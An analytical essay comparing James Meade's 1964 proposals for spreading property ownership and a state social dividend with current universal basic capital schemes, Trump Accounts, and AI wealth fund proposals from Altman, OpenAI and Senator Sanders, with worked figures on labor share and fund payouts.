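# James Meade's ownership proposals compared with universal basic capital and AI wealth funds

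## Meade's problem: what happens when machines earn most of the income

Universal basic capital, AI wealth funds and the Windfall Clause are proposals for sharing the income that artificial intelligence may bring to the owners of capital. Universal basic capital (UBC) would give every person investments of their own. An AI wealth fund would hold investments for the public and could pay out the returns. Under the Windfall Clause, AI firms would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The British economist James Meade took up the same problem for automated factories in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He asked what people would do if output per hour of work became extremely high and nearly all of it went to a few property owners.

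Meade (1907–1995) advised the Labour government of 1945–50 and later won a Nobel prize (openDemocracy, *Citizen ownership*). He was active as an economist for 65 years, according to Atkinson and Weale's British Academy memoir of him (2000). His short 1964 book grew out of lectures he gave in Stockholm that May. Most of it concerns the ownership of property, but the argument starts with wages.

In Meade's account, wages serve two purposes: they guide how employers use labor, and they provide the income most people live on. Where workers are plentiful and machines scarce, a low wage encourages employers to choose methods that use many workers and few machines, so the country produces more with the resources it has. But the wage at which employers can put everyone to productive use may not support a family.

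Mauritius was Meade's extreme case. The elimination of malaria there in 1946–7 had cut the death rate from about 44 to 14 per thousand, and the population was growing by 3% a year on an island with little spare land or capital. Efficiency called for very low wages. Sugar estates would then weed by hand instead of importing herbicides, dockers would go on loading sugar in bags, and the island could save the cost of silos, special vehicles and a deeper harbor. A new tea industry might also be able to compete with Ceylon's. Instead, sugar wages rose by some 45% between 1956 and 1959 while the cost of living stayed flat, because the unions were using wage increases to capture some of the estates' profits. Meade thought this was natural but ruinous for employment. In a country so crowded that one more worker adds nothing to output, the efficient wage is zero, and at that wage the whole national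 income goes to the owners of land and capital.

A rich country can reach the same position through automation. Efficiency requires a wage equal to the marginal product of labor, the output that one more worker adds. The amount available to share out depends on the average product, total output divided by the number of workers. Suppose 100 workers produce £100,000 a week with automated machinery, and one more worker would add £200. Competition then sets everyone's weekly wage at about £200, so workers receive about £20,000 in total and the owners of the machinery receive about £80,000. The labor share, the part of total income earned from work, equals the marginal product divided by the average product, here £200/£1,000, or 20%. Better machines that raise the average product without changing the marginal product will lower the labor share without cutting anyone's pay.

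Meade also thought pay could fall outright. If the automated industries needed too few workers to employ both the new entrants to a growing workforce and the people whose old machines had been scrapped, those left over would have to work on obsolete equipment or in domestic service, at whatever wage would get them hired. The country would become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius", with a few extremely rich owners, a small workforce in the automated industries, and many poorly paid butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called this the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and thought it hideous.

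### How much the labor share matters

Meade wrote the labor share as *q*, so that income from property is 1 − *q*. The share of all income going to the richest 5% of people is then

*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*

where *p* is their share of all property income and *l* their share of all earnings. For the United Kingdom in 1959 he put *p* at 66% and *l* at 17%, both very roughly.

| Labor share *q* | Richest 5%: from property | Richest 5%: from earnings | Their share of all income |
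|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3% | 16.2% | about 19% |
| 85% | 9.9% | 14.5% | about 24% |
| 75% | 16.5% | 12.8% | about 29% |
| 50% (added here, not Meade's) | 33.0% | 8.5% | 41.5% |

The last row extends Meade's calculation to a labor share that his own table does not include, and like the other rows it holds *p* and *l* at their 1959 values. The formula can also be written as *i* = *l* + (*p* − *l*)(1 − *q*), so each ten-point fall in the labor share shifts about 4.9% of all income to the richest 5%. The size of that shift depends only on the gap between *p* and *l*, which is why Meade was interested in ownership. If the richest 5%'s share of property income equaled their share of earnings, they would still receive 17% of all income even if the labor share fell to zero.

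The inputs are less reliable than the formula. Tax returns badly understated property income, partly because they left out the gains shareholders make when companies retain their profits. Meade added back these gains, the income of life-insurance funds and the benefit of living in one's own house. This gave him about 16% for 1 − *q*, so the 85% row is the realistic one for 1959. The 66% also depends on ranking people by total income. When people are ranked by wealth, the top 5% owned 75% of personal property and received 92% of the income from it.

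Meade also worried that much of what the figures count as earnings is a return on education. He used an estimate that education made up 40% of all capital, physical and educational, in the United States in 1957. Free elementary schools had spread this kind of capital far more widely than shares or land. So if automation makes training less valuable, part of what workers lose as *q* falls is the return on the only capital many of them have.

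### Why higher wages and income tax were not enough

Meade thought that holding wages up, by law or by union pressure, would do harm in trades where employers can vary the number of workers, above all in personal services, which would become too expensive to sell. He granted that in a single automated industry, where each machine needs a fixed crew, a higher wage might come mostly out of profits. If a minimum wage covers only some industries, the people shut out of them crowd into the rest and push pay there lower still. If it covers every job, and the government does not let inflation erode it, some people have no job at all. He thought it better to avoid both outcomes by rationing hours so that everyone gets a little work, but he called this "unemployment-sharing". It stops people who want to work from doing so, including those who would provide cheap services to other workers.

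Meade thought that taxing the rich to top up the incomes of the poor works better, because the wage can then fall to its efficient level without leaving anyone destitute. But where most income comes from property owned by a few people, making incomes substantially more equal requires extremely steep tax rates, which discourage work, saving, innovation and risk-taking. Meade was sure that steep rates have this effect, but he left open how large it is.

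His other objection would hold even if the tax did no economic damage. Property gives its owner bargaining strength and independence as well as an income. Someone with capital can refuse a bad employer or stand up to an official because they can live on that capital for a while, whereas someone without it has to keep earning wages or qualifying for public money. Taxes and benefits could equalise their incomes and still leave this difference, which Meade described as "an unequal distribution of power and status". The argument is strongest against means-tested benefits. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, removes the need to qualify, but its recipients still depend on a legislature to keep paying, and it gives them no asset to sell in an emergency.

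The remaining option was to change who owns capital, and Meade described two ways to do it. In what he called a property-owning democracy, capital stays private but is spread widely enough that every citizen has an income from property. In his "Socialist State", the state owns capital free of debt and can use the returns to pay every citizen an equal social dividend. He wanted to combine the two, mostly to supplement the welfare state rather than replace it.

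### Is AI lowering the labor share?

Meade considered it "possible, though not certain" that automation would make the problem worse. He thought property in Britain was already unequal enough in 1959 to justify reform, so his case did not rest entirely on that forecast. But the urgency of reform depends on how *q* changes.

Labor's share of income has fallen in the United States. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives labor's share of nonfarm business income as 66.2% at the end of 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times'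 *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Because this is a different measure, the lower figure does not show a further drop, but it puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of the economy's income. None of these figures can be used directly in Meade's formula, because his *q* is a share of personal income.

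The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the decline in labor's share. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a November 2026 speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr placed the start of the decline in 2001, after decades in which the share had stayed between 60% and 65%. On Phillips's figures, it has mostly been around 54% to 57% since 2010. So about nine of the thirteen points lost since 1960 had gone before generative AI existed. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks recent US productivity gains also predate AI.

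*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of what very fast AI adoption might do to an economy, treats the long decline as having begun before AI. It attributes the decline first to globalization and automation, and later to the rise of "superstar" firms, the very large and profitable companies that dominate their industries. The role of older automation gives Meade some support, since he had industrial control systems in mind. The evidence for AI as a cause is much weaker. A record low in 2026 is consistent with AI having begun to matter, but aggregate figures like these cannot separate its effect from the existing trend.

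In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), whether AI lowers labor's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily employers switch between AI and workers as their relative cost changes. More AI lowers labor's share if the elasticity is above 1 and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. Wages fall only above a second, higher threshold. The model's baseline lies between the two thresholds, so workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. The effect is modest, with a 10% expansion of AI lowering labor's share by about 1%, from 53% of output to roughly 52.5%.

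Meade was right to be uncertain. He had the same elasticity in mind and suspected that automation might reduce it, with each machine needing a fixed number of workers. In that case, accumulating more machines would raise labor's share, and his Paradise could come about only if each new generation of machines had a strong enough bias toward saving labor.

The starkest forecast of a vanishing labor share comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means that computers can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, or "compute". He also assumes that compute grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, in the sense that the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it; producing energy is one of his examples. Other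 work, such as arts and crafts, is supplementary, and growth can continue without any increase in it. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay with humans. In the simplest version, where everything is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* converts compute into output. People still earn wages, because using them saves compute that has other uses. But total wages are *AH*, which stays put while *Q* grows, so the labor share *H*/(*Q* + *H*) tends to zero. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo mentions two ways to deal with that: a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing its returns.

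This is a result about the long run. He estimates the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Several billion brains come to more than 10²⁴. If a machine needs as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, compute would have to grow several thousandfold before machines earned even half of all income. More efficient software would bring that point closer.

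Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would not be poorer than before AGI. If some of them withdrew to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much as they used to. A competitive economy uses workers where they add most to output, so their pay outside the zone must be at least as high. This argument applies only to total wages, so individual workers could still lose. In the model, total wages rise smoothly during the transition if compute is the scarce factor. If compute is plentiful and each new algorithm is used as soon as it works, people whose last remaining task becomes automatable take a sudden pay cut.

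The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, the people in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for it, and total wages can fall. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce factors would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." Meade would have asked who "we" are, because most of the best land in Mauritius belonged to rich estate owners, who would have received the higher rents.

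## Capital owned by individuals: Meade's property-owning democracy and universal basic capital

Meade hoped that spreading private property would change why people worked. If every citizen drew a large part of their income from capital, employers would have to pay very well for unpleasant jobs, and someone who wanted to paint or act could live modestly without "starving in a garret". People would still sell personal services, but to customers of equal income and status rather than to rich patrons. Sharing out property once would not be enough if market forces then concentrated it again, so before proposing reforms he tried to work out why some fortunes grow faster than others.

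### How fortunes grow

Take a person with property *K* who earns *E* from work. If the rate of return is *V*, the property brings in *VK* a year. If the person saves a fraction *S* of their total income, the property grows each year at the rate

*k* = *S*(*E* + *VK*)/*K* = *SE*/*K* + *SV*

Relative inequality narrows when small fortunes have a higher *k* than large ones, and widens when they have a lower one.

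Earnings help small fortunes grow proportionally faster, because even modest savings from a wage are large compared with a tiny property. But large fortunes earn a higher rate of return, which Meade attributed to the rich having better advice and being able to take risks more safely by spreading them. In Britain, the top 5% owned 75% of property in 1960 and received 92% of property income in 1959, which implies a return nearly four times everyone else's, although the two percentages cover slightly different populations. Saving can widen or narrow the gap in wealth, because people with high incomes can save a larger fraction, but those who already own a lot have less need to.

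Suppose two people each earn $50,000 in wages. One owns $10,000, saves 5% of income and gets a 3% return, while the other owns $10 million, saves 40% and gets 6%. The small fortune grows by about 25% a year and the large one by 2.6%. If both lose their wages and nothing else changes, growth falls to 0.15% and 2.4%. Automation that destroys earnings therefore removes the main way small owners can catch up.

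Meade's appendix works out the long-run version of this for two people with the same saving habits and investment opportunities but different starting fortunes. If wages grow faster than *SV* − *θ*, where *S* is now the fraction saved from each extra pound of income and *θ* measures how much owning property discourages saving, each person's property settles at the same multiple of their earnings. The richer person's head start then fades, although better-paid people still end up with more. If wages grow more slowly than that, income from property grows without limit relative to earnings, and the head start is permanent. Meade thought it very likely that the head start would fade, but his calculation assumed a roughly constant labor share, an assumption that AI puts in doubt.

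The rich tend to marry the rich, so large inheritances mix with small ones less than they would if people married at random. Couples with few children also leave each child a larger share of their property. Luck keeps changing the distribution of wealth too, as when an able man like Henry Ford has the right idea at the right time and place.

### Meade's reforms

Britain in 1964 taxed estates at rates that rose from 1% at £5,000 to 80% above £1 million. The rate depended on the size of the whole estate, so dividing it among many heirs did not reduce the tax. Owners could avoid the duty altogether by giving their property away long enough before they died. Meade wanted to tax gifts and bequests alike and to give owners a reason to spread their wealth. Setting the rate by the size of each bequest would encourage them to split their estates, but perhaps only among people who were already rich.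 Setting it by the heir's existing wealth would encourage them to leave property to poorer people. On a scale Meade drew up for this second approach, the duty on a legacy of £100,000 would be £49,000 if the heir owned nothing and £89,000 if the heir already had £100,000. Ten legacies of £10,000 to people without property would not be taxed.

Meade's final program instead based the tax on the total a person had received in gifts and inheritances over a lifetime. People would not pay a higher rate because they had saved, and they could not reduce their tax by receiving a fortune in installments. This approach would do somewhat less to promote equality, because a self-made millionaire could still inherit at a low rate.

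Meade also proposed an annual tax on wealth, with higher rates for larger fortunes. He expected it to discourage enterprise less than a tax on investment income, which falls most heavily on successful risky ventures and leaves idle cash untaxed. A wealth tax treats both alike. He accepted that it would reduce saving by the rich, and wanted the state to use the revenue to build up public capital.

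Other measures would help people with little property to acquire some. Investment trusts could pool small savings and put them into shares with higher returns, and council tenants could buy their homes in installments. Employee share schemes would give workers part of the firm, though highly automated firms have few workers to benefit. Meade was more cautious about education. Universal schooling had made earning power more equal, but selecting the ablest students for university could make it less equal by concentrating ability, high pay and property in the same people.

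The last item of Meade's six-point program was a eugenic proposal to lower the fertility of people with low earning capacity relative to everyone else, by making contraception easy to get and taxing high earners without children more heavily than those with children. Meade called himself "a radical in politics, but a believer in Eugenics" and ruled out compulsion. He argued that as opportunities became more equal, earnings would increasingly reflect innate ability. His evidence was poor. His table comparing the earning power of property owners and their children had a question mark in every cell. He took his figures on intelligence from Cyril Burt, and acknowledged in a note added in 1992 that critics had severely attacked Burt's methods. The tax and ownership reforms do not depend on this part of the program.

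Emigration was the difficulty that worried Meade most. A country that limited its largest fortunes might lose able and enterprising people to countries that did not, so he wanted liberal countries to adopt broadly similar policies.

### Universal basic capital

UBC starts instead with people who own little. In *Universal Basic Capital*, an essay in the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, Berggruen and Gardels present it as a way to give everyone an ownership stake in AI. Their basic model is a wealth fund, with compulsory or voluntary membership, in which each citizen has an investment account. They call this "pre-distribution", which the Berggruen Institute's *Universal Capital* explains as sharing wealth broadly as the economy produces it, instead of letting it accumulate unequally and redistributing it afterward.

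Berggruen and Gardels contrast this with UBI, which they regard as a handout that divides society into givers and takers. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, because somebody has to pay for the first deposit in an account, and if a tax on technology companies funds it, that is also redistribution. The difference is that people receive an asset they keep rather than a payment that depends on next year's budget. Gardels makes a better case in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* when he stresses that the state would only collect the assets and pass them on, without becoming their owner.

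The largest existing example in the essay is Australia's superannuation system, which requires contributions from wages and has accumulated nearly $4.2 trillion. It is a good way to turn earnings into capital, but it cannot do much for people who have lost their jobs. Berggruen and Gardels recognize this, and also that tax breaks for saving mostly help people who can already save. They cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings.

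They therefore look for money from elsewhere:

- **A data tax.** Consultants working for the Berggruen Institute modeled a 1% tax on large companies' California revenue from user platforms, targeted advertising and sales of personal data. On 2021 figures it would have raised $434 million a year, or about $11 for each Californian. Including AI models trained on people's data would raise more.
- **Company shares.** Firms could hand over equity in place of the tax. Gardels suggests an annual levy of 1% of the market value of the big technology companies, payable in shares, as in Sam Altman's American Equity Fund. Each trillion dollars of company value would yield $10 billion a year, enough to give $1,000 to every child born in the United States over nearly three years.
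- **Repayable loans.** The government would lend each child $1,000 and take it back without interest after 18 years. At a 7% annual return the account would reach about $3,380, leaving $2,380 after repayment. The government would bear the cost of 18 years' interest, and someone would have to cover the loss if the investments did badly.

### The accounts that exist

Britain's Child Trust Fund ran from 2003 to 2011. Berggruen and Gardels report that it created 6.3 million accounts, worth £9 billion in April 2023, of which the government had contributed only £2 billion. The average account therefore held roughly £1,430, including about £320 of public money. Berggruen and Gardels call the fund a clear success in encouraging saving, but the other £7 billion combines family contributions with investment growth, and some of those families would have saved anyway. The fund's closure is more instructive,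 because a new government stopped opening accounts but children who already had one kept it, whereas abolishing a cash benefit would have ended their payments.

The United States has gone further with Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children created by a 2025 law. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, only citizens born from 2025 through 2028 with a Social Security number qualify for a $1,000 federal deposit, and a parent has to request it even if the Treasury has already opened the account. Berggruen and Gardels wrongly describe the deposit as going to every American child under eight. On October 1, 2026, the Treasury announced that every eligible child under 18 with a Social Security number now had an account (*Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts*, 2026). This added over 60 million children, and the president put the total at 70 million (ABC News, *Trump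 announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts*, 2026). Most of the 70 million were born before 2025, so they have an account without the $1,000.

Before automatic enrollment, families had opened 7 million accounts. The Treasury secretary said 86% of participants came from families earning under $200,000 (Bramwell 2026, *7 Million Trump Accounts Have Been Opened, Administration Says*). Since most American families earn less than that, this is weak evidence that poorer families are joining. Families put in nearly $125 million of their own money in the first five days, and 70% of the contributions were below $250 (Datoc 2026, *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days*).

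California's CalKIDS program, which Berggruen and Gardels count as a version of UBC, invests up to $1,500 for a child's college costs. Beyond that, the state is only exploring the idea. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026) lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies that Gavin Newsom's May 2026 order tells the state to explore. The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), the order itself, does not use the phrase. It asks officials to look for ways to expand worker ownership and to review severance pay in the form of shares. It also asks for options for directing some of AI companies' revenue to socially useful AI, but none for directing it to individual accounts. The ownership measures are close to Meade's employee shares, and they would leave out anyone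 who is neither employed nor being laid off.

Newsom has also been wary of the taxes in Meade's program, at least at the state level. In June he called for a national tax on billionaires while opposing a Californian one (CBS News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom proposes federal billionaire tax*). In October he backed a ballot measure to ban future wealth taxes in California (Kuang 2026, *Gavin Newsom backs measure to kill the billionaire tax*). Meade's worry about emigration applies more strongly to a state than to a country, because moving to Nevada is easier than leaving the United States. Berggruen and Gardels see the same risk in a data tax that only California imposes.

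### Would small accounts change who owns capital?

With a labor share of 50%, Meade's formula and his British figures give the richest 5% of people 41.5% of all income. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, this group would receive 5% of property income instead of 66%, and its share of all income would fall to 11% (2.5% from property and 8.5% from work). This is the largest reduction that spreading ownership could achieve without also making pay more equal.

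To hold the richest 5% to their 1959 share of about 24% of all income while the labor share fell to 50%, equal accounts would need about 56% of the country's property. This assumes that the property is taken proportionally from its present owners and earns the same return, so that if the accounts held a fraction *s* of all property, the richest 5% would receive (66 − 61*s*)% of property income. Gardels would eventually extend his levy to every business worth more than $5 billion, but he would stop at 5% of each company's equity. Even if the levy took 5% of all property, the richest 5% would still receive 40% of all income. The British figures are old, but no plausible update would make a 5% transfer large enough to hold the richest 5% to their 1959 share.

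Trump Accounts are much smaller again. About 14 million children are likely to be born in the four qualifying years. If all of them claimed the $1,000 and it earned 7% a year, their accounts would be worth less than $50 billion in total when they turned 18, about 1% of what Australians already hold in superannuation. Each child would have $3,380, which would bring in $237 a year if left invested at 7%. The oldest will turn 18 in 2043, so an adult who loses a job to AI before then would get nothing from these accounts.

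Gardels replies that the accounts are only a beginning and that UBC is meant to build wealth from below as well as limit it at the top. The growth formula partly supports him. Low-cost index funds, which buy a small piece of every large company, give a child's account nearly the same return as a rich investor's shares, as Meade wanted investment trusts to do. A locked account can also grow faster than a large fortune, because it reinvests everything it earns while rich owners spend part of their returns.

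But families differ in how much they can add. Berggruen and Gardels put the limit on family contributions at $5,000 a year. A family that pays in the full amount for 18 years, with a 7% annual return, will give its child about $173,000, some fifty times what a child with only the federal deposit will have. Larger public deposits for poorer children would narrow that gap. Reducing existing large fortunes would still require something like Meade's taxes on inheritance and wealth, which UBC's advocates mostly leave out.

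### Freedom to sell

People who need money will sell their capital, mostly to people who have money to spare. If half the population has less than $500 in savings, people who gain access to an account at 18 may soon spend the money on rent or debts. Ownership would then become concentrated again, even if every child had started with the same amount.

A permanent ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the independence that Meade valued in property. Someone who may only collect the dividends cannot leave a bad employer unless the dividends are enough to live on, and cannot sell the assets in an emergency. UBC would then be close to a UBI whose size depends on the stock market.

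Existing and proposed schemes compromise by making owners wait to sell. Trump Accounts hold funds that track broad US share indices, and once the child turns 18 the rules for ordinary retirement accounts mostly apply, according to the US government's investor page *Trump Accounts*. People can generally withdraw money early under those rules, but they owe tax on it and usually a 10% penalty before age 59½. One plan that Gardels describes would make adults wait at least 20 years and give shares only to those who vote in elections. The wait protects the capital while it grows. The voting condition makes ownership depend on satisfying a public authority, though property is supposed to end that kind of dependence.

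A better compromise would let people sell part of their holding at any time while the rest stayed locked. Some would still run down the part they could sell, so the scheme would need new deposits for each generation. Meade's lifetime tax on inheritances would help, because it applies every time property passes from one owner to another, whatever happened to the original shares.

### Why give capital instead of cash?

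Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, take seriously the objection that even if owning capital is useful, a government could pay everyone a UBI and let those who want shares buy them. They compare this objection to the old argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps, and they rank schemes by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

| Scheme | What citizens control |
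|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing; they rely on owners' continued generosity |
| UBI | Their votes for a government that taxes and regulates firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A government that is also a shareholder |
| UBC | Their own shares, with dividends and possibly votes |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Specific machines that they can direct or shut down |

The kill switch, a deliberately extreme case, would let citizens turn off some of the machines. It would replace workers' power to strike once their labor was no longer worth much. Trammell and Ho mention the worry that democracy and the welfare state spread partly because industrial economies needed skilled, organized workers, and that a government might stop paying a UBI to people whose work nobody needs. They also give a good reason to doubt it. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor employers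 value little, and these transfers have lasted.

They still offer three reasons for a government to hand out capital. People might save too little of a cash payment or invest it badly, particularly if they grew up expecting to live on wages. Concentrated ownership might also harm everyone else by giving a few owners of autonomous machines too much political power, and individuals would not take that into account when deciding how to spend their own UBI. Large investors may also be able to buy assets that small ones cannot, or manage assets more cheaply.

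The argument from political power is the strongest of these, because it applies even if everyone invests sensibly. A person who sells their shares for a good price may be better off but leave the country more dependent on a few owners. But the argument justifies UBC only if the accounts give their holders real control, and the present ones give little. Fund managers normally cast the votes for shares in an index fund, so a child with a Trump Account has a claim on companies' profits but almost no say in what they do. Citizens would need the right to direct those votes or to choose someone to cast them.

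Shares also have an advantage over a UBI if a company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho note that shareholders can keep receiving dividends, while a government that relies on taxing the company may lose the revenue. Once the shares have changed hands, this partly answers Meade's worry about emigration. Shareholders still depend on the state, because courts have to enforce property rights and a government willing to cut off a UBI could also tax dividends heavily or seize the shares. But taking something people already own is probably harder politically than failing to renew a payment, as the Child Trust Fund suggests.

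If only very large investors can buy into private AI companies, millions of citizens with a few thousand dollars each would do better to invest through a single public fund than through individual accounts.

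## Capital owned in common: Meade's social dividend and AI wealth funds

Meade's second remedy, a social dividend from state-owned capital, would give each citizen the same income from property as owning an equal private share.

Meade had held this idea for three decades by 1964. Van Trier, in *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*, traces the term to a policy paper that Meade wrote for the Labour Party in 1935. In that paper, Meade insisted that the state should own capital without owing interest to its former owners. When Labour nationalized coal and the railways after 1945, it compensated the owners with government bonds, so the state took over management while the former owners kept an income from property.

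### Managing industry and owning capital

Meade separated management from ownership with British figures from the early 1960s. The country's land, buildings, machinery and stocks of goods were worth about £50 billion (*K*). The state managed £21 billion of this (*Kₛ*), or 42%, but it owed £28 billion to private lenders (*D*). Net social ownership, the capital the state holds minus the public debt as a fraction of all capital, was therefore

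(*Kₛ* − *D*)/*K* = (21 − 28)/50 = −14%

Britain was half socialist in its management of property, but Meade called it "anti-Socialist" in its ownership because private owners had claims worth 114% of all the country's real property.

The state can raise its net ownership by buying assets or by paying off debt. Meade treated the two as equivalent, since assets bring in profits and paying off debt saves interest. AI may make them differ, because paying off a bond saves a fixed amount, whereas shares pay more if a growing part of national income goes to the owners of machines. A government worried about a fall in labor's share of income therefore has a reason to hold shares even while it is in debt. But if it borrows to buy them, its net ownership rises only if the shares earn more than the debt costs.

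Public ownership also makes it easier for a country to save. Private saving may fall once nobody is very rich, and a government that makes up the difference by raising taxes weakens the incentive to work. A government that already receives the profits can reinvest some of them instead.

Meade still did not want the state to own everything, because private property gives people security. If security were all that mattered, he wrote, the state could print £1,000,000 of public debt for every citizen and tax each of them enough to cover the interest. Everyone would become a millionaire with the same after-tax income as before. But Britain had about 54 million people, so the new debt would be roughly a thousand times the value of everything in the country. The tax needed to pay the interest would take nearly all of each extra pound people earned, and "economic life would grind to a standstill."

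The example exaggerates the drawback of private property, because taxpayers have to cover the interest on public debt, while the owners of private machines earn their income from what the machines produce. The milder drawback is that a state with no income from capital has to tax people for everything it spends. Meade thought the best balance lay between the extremes. He could not say where, but he had a hunch that Britain should be well above −14%.

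Meade's later work kept the social dividend but no longer had the state manage firms. His papers on "Agathotopia", which he began publishing in 1989, describe a society he thought good enough rather than perfect. In it, the state pays everyone a tax-free dividend whether or not they work. Meade called the ownership side "Topsy Turvy Nationalization". As openDemocracy describes it, a state investment fund would hold assets across the economy and pass the returns to citizens, and the state would generally not take over or run firms. This reverses the nationalizations of the 1940s, since the state receives income from firms without controlling them.

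### Norway and Alaska

Many governments already have a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns. A citizens' wealth fund is one that a government runs for the benefit of all citizens, often paying them a dividend. Norway's fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad, and the government spends roughly the expected return through its ordinary budget. Norwegians benefit through better services or lower taxes rather than direct payments.

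Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts Alaska's Permanent Fund at $91 billion. The fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982, which peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026. Alaska has about 740,000 people, so the fund holds about $123,000 per resident, and the 2026 dividend is about 1% of that. The fund also helps pay for the state budget, which leaves less money for dividends.

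### Altman's American Equity Fund

Altman (2021), the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain value would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would distribute both to every adult. Altman thought that after a decade each adult would get about $13,500 a year, on these assumptions:

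- US companies, worth $50 trillion in 2021, double in value to $100 trillion.
- Private land, worth $30 trillion, doubles to $60 trillion.
- The tax itself lowers both values by 15%, which leaves $136 trillion.
- A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion a year for 250 million adults.

This comes to $13,600 each, about $8,500 in shares and $5,100 in cash. Without the doubling it would be $6,800. Both figures include tax from every company, although Altman meant to exempt smaller ones. He also would not charge the full rate until the economy had grown by 50%, which took the 13 years to 2019. Growing by 50% in ten years would require growth of just over 4% a year.

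Altman's fund would own very little itself, because it would distribute its shares to people. If it kept them, the other shareholders' part of each company would shrink by 2.5% a year, to about 78% after ten years (0.975¹⁰). The fund would then own the other 22%, and it would own half after about 27 years. Altman's version is closer to universal basic capital. People could sell the shares they had already received, but they could not sell or borrow against their future distributions.

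### OpenAI's proposal and the Sanders bill

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would keep its assets. The fund could own a diversified mix of AI companies and firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the plan as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the initial money, but OpenAI leaves that for companies and policymakers to settle. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Nobody can estimate the dividend until someone decides who will pay into the fund and how much.

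Bernie Sanders, the independent U.S. senator from Vermont, made a more specific proposal on June 18, 2026, when he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half the stock of large AI companies in a one-time tax. According to its summary, the bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would have 90 days to hand over the shares and 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses.

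*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion. Each year it would pay 5% of its value to the Treasury, enough for just over $1,000 per person. The bill's supporters also want the money to improve health care, education and housing, but paying everyone $1,000 would use nearly all of it.

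Unlike Meade's fund, this one would use its votes, and a commission of seven would try to block company decisions that it thought harmful. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. Separate seats would go to representatives of labor, privacy and public safety, and to experts in AI safety and fund management.

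About seven in ten Americans supported a transfer of half the companies' stock in a June 2026 survey that Schena cites. The bill was nevertheless unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it as in committee in August. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. The Trump administration is also interested in public shareholdings. It has made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, according to Schena, and in June Vice President JD Vance indicated that the White House would support taking stakes in AI companies too. The income from the existing stakes goes to the government and is not earmarked for a particular purpose.

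### Meade's dilemma about a capital levy

A capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth, looks like the fastest way to raise net social ownership, but Meade saw a serious objection to it. People will stop accumulating capital unless they believe that the state will not repeat the levy. They will believe this only if the first levy takes so much that the state does not need another, and a levy that large is extremely hard to carry out.

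Collecting the tax in shares removes some of the difficulty, because owners do not have to sell anything to raise cash and nobody has to value a company to take half its stock. Splitting companies is harder. Google, for instance, uses its AI models throughout its search engine and would have three months to decide which business they belonged to.

The bill does worse on credibility. Losing half their stock would be a huge loss for the companies, but $1,000 a year is little for a person who has lost a job, so voters would have good reason to ask for more. Each company would pay the tax only once, but any firm that later reached $200 million in AI sales would also owe half its stock. If investors put $100 million into a start-up and expected their stake to be worth $180 million by that point, the tax would leave them with $90 million, so they would be better off investing elsewhere.

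Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That might deter existing companies from moving, but it would not stop someone from starting a new company in Canada.

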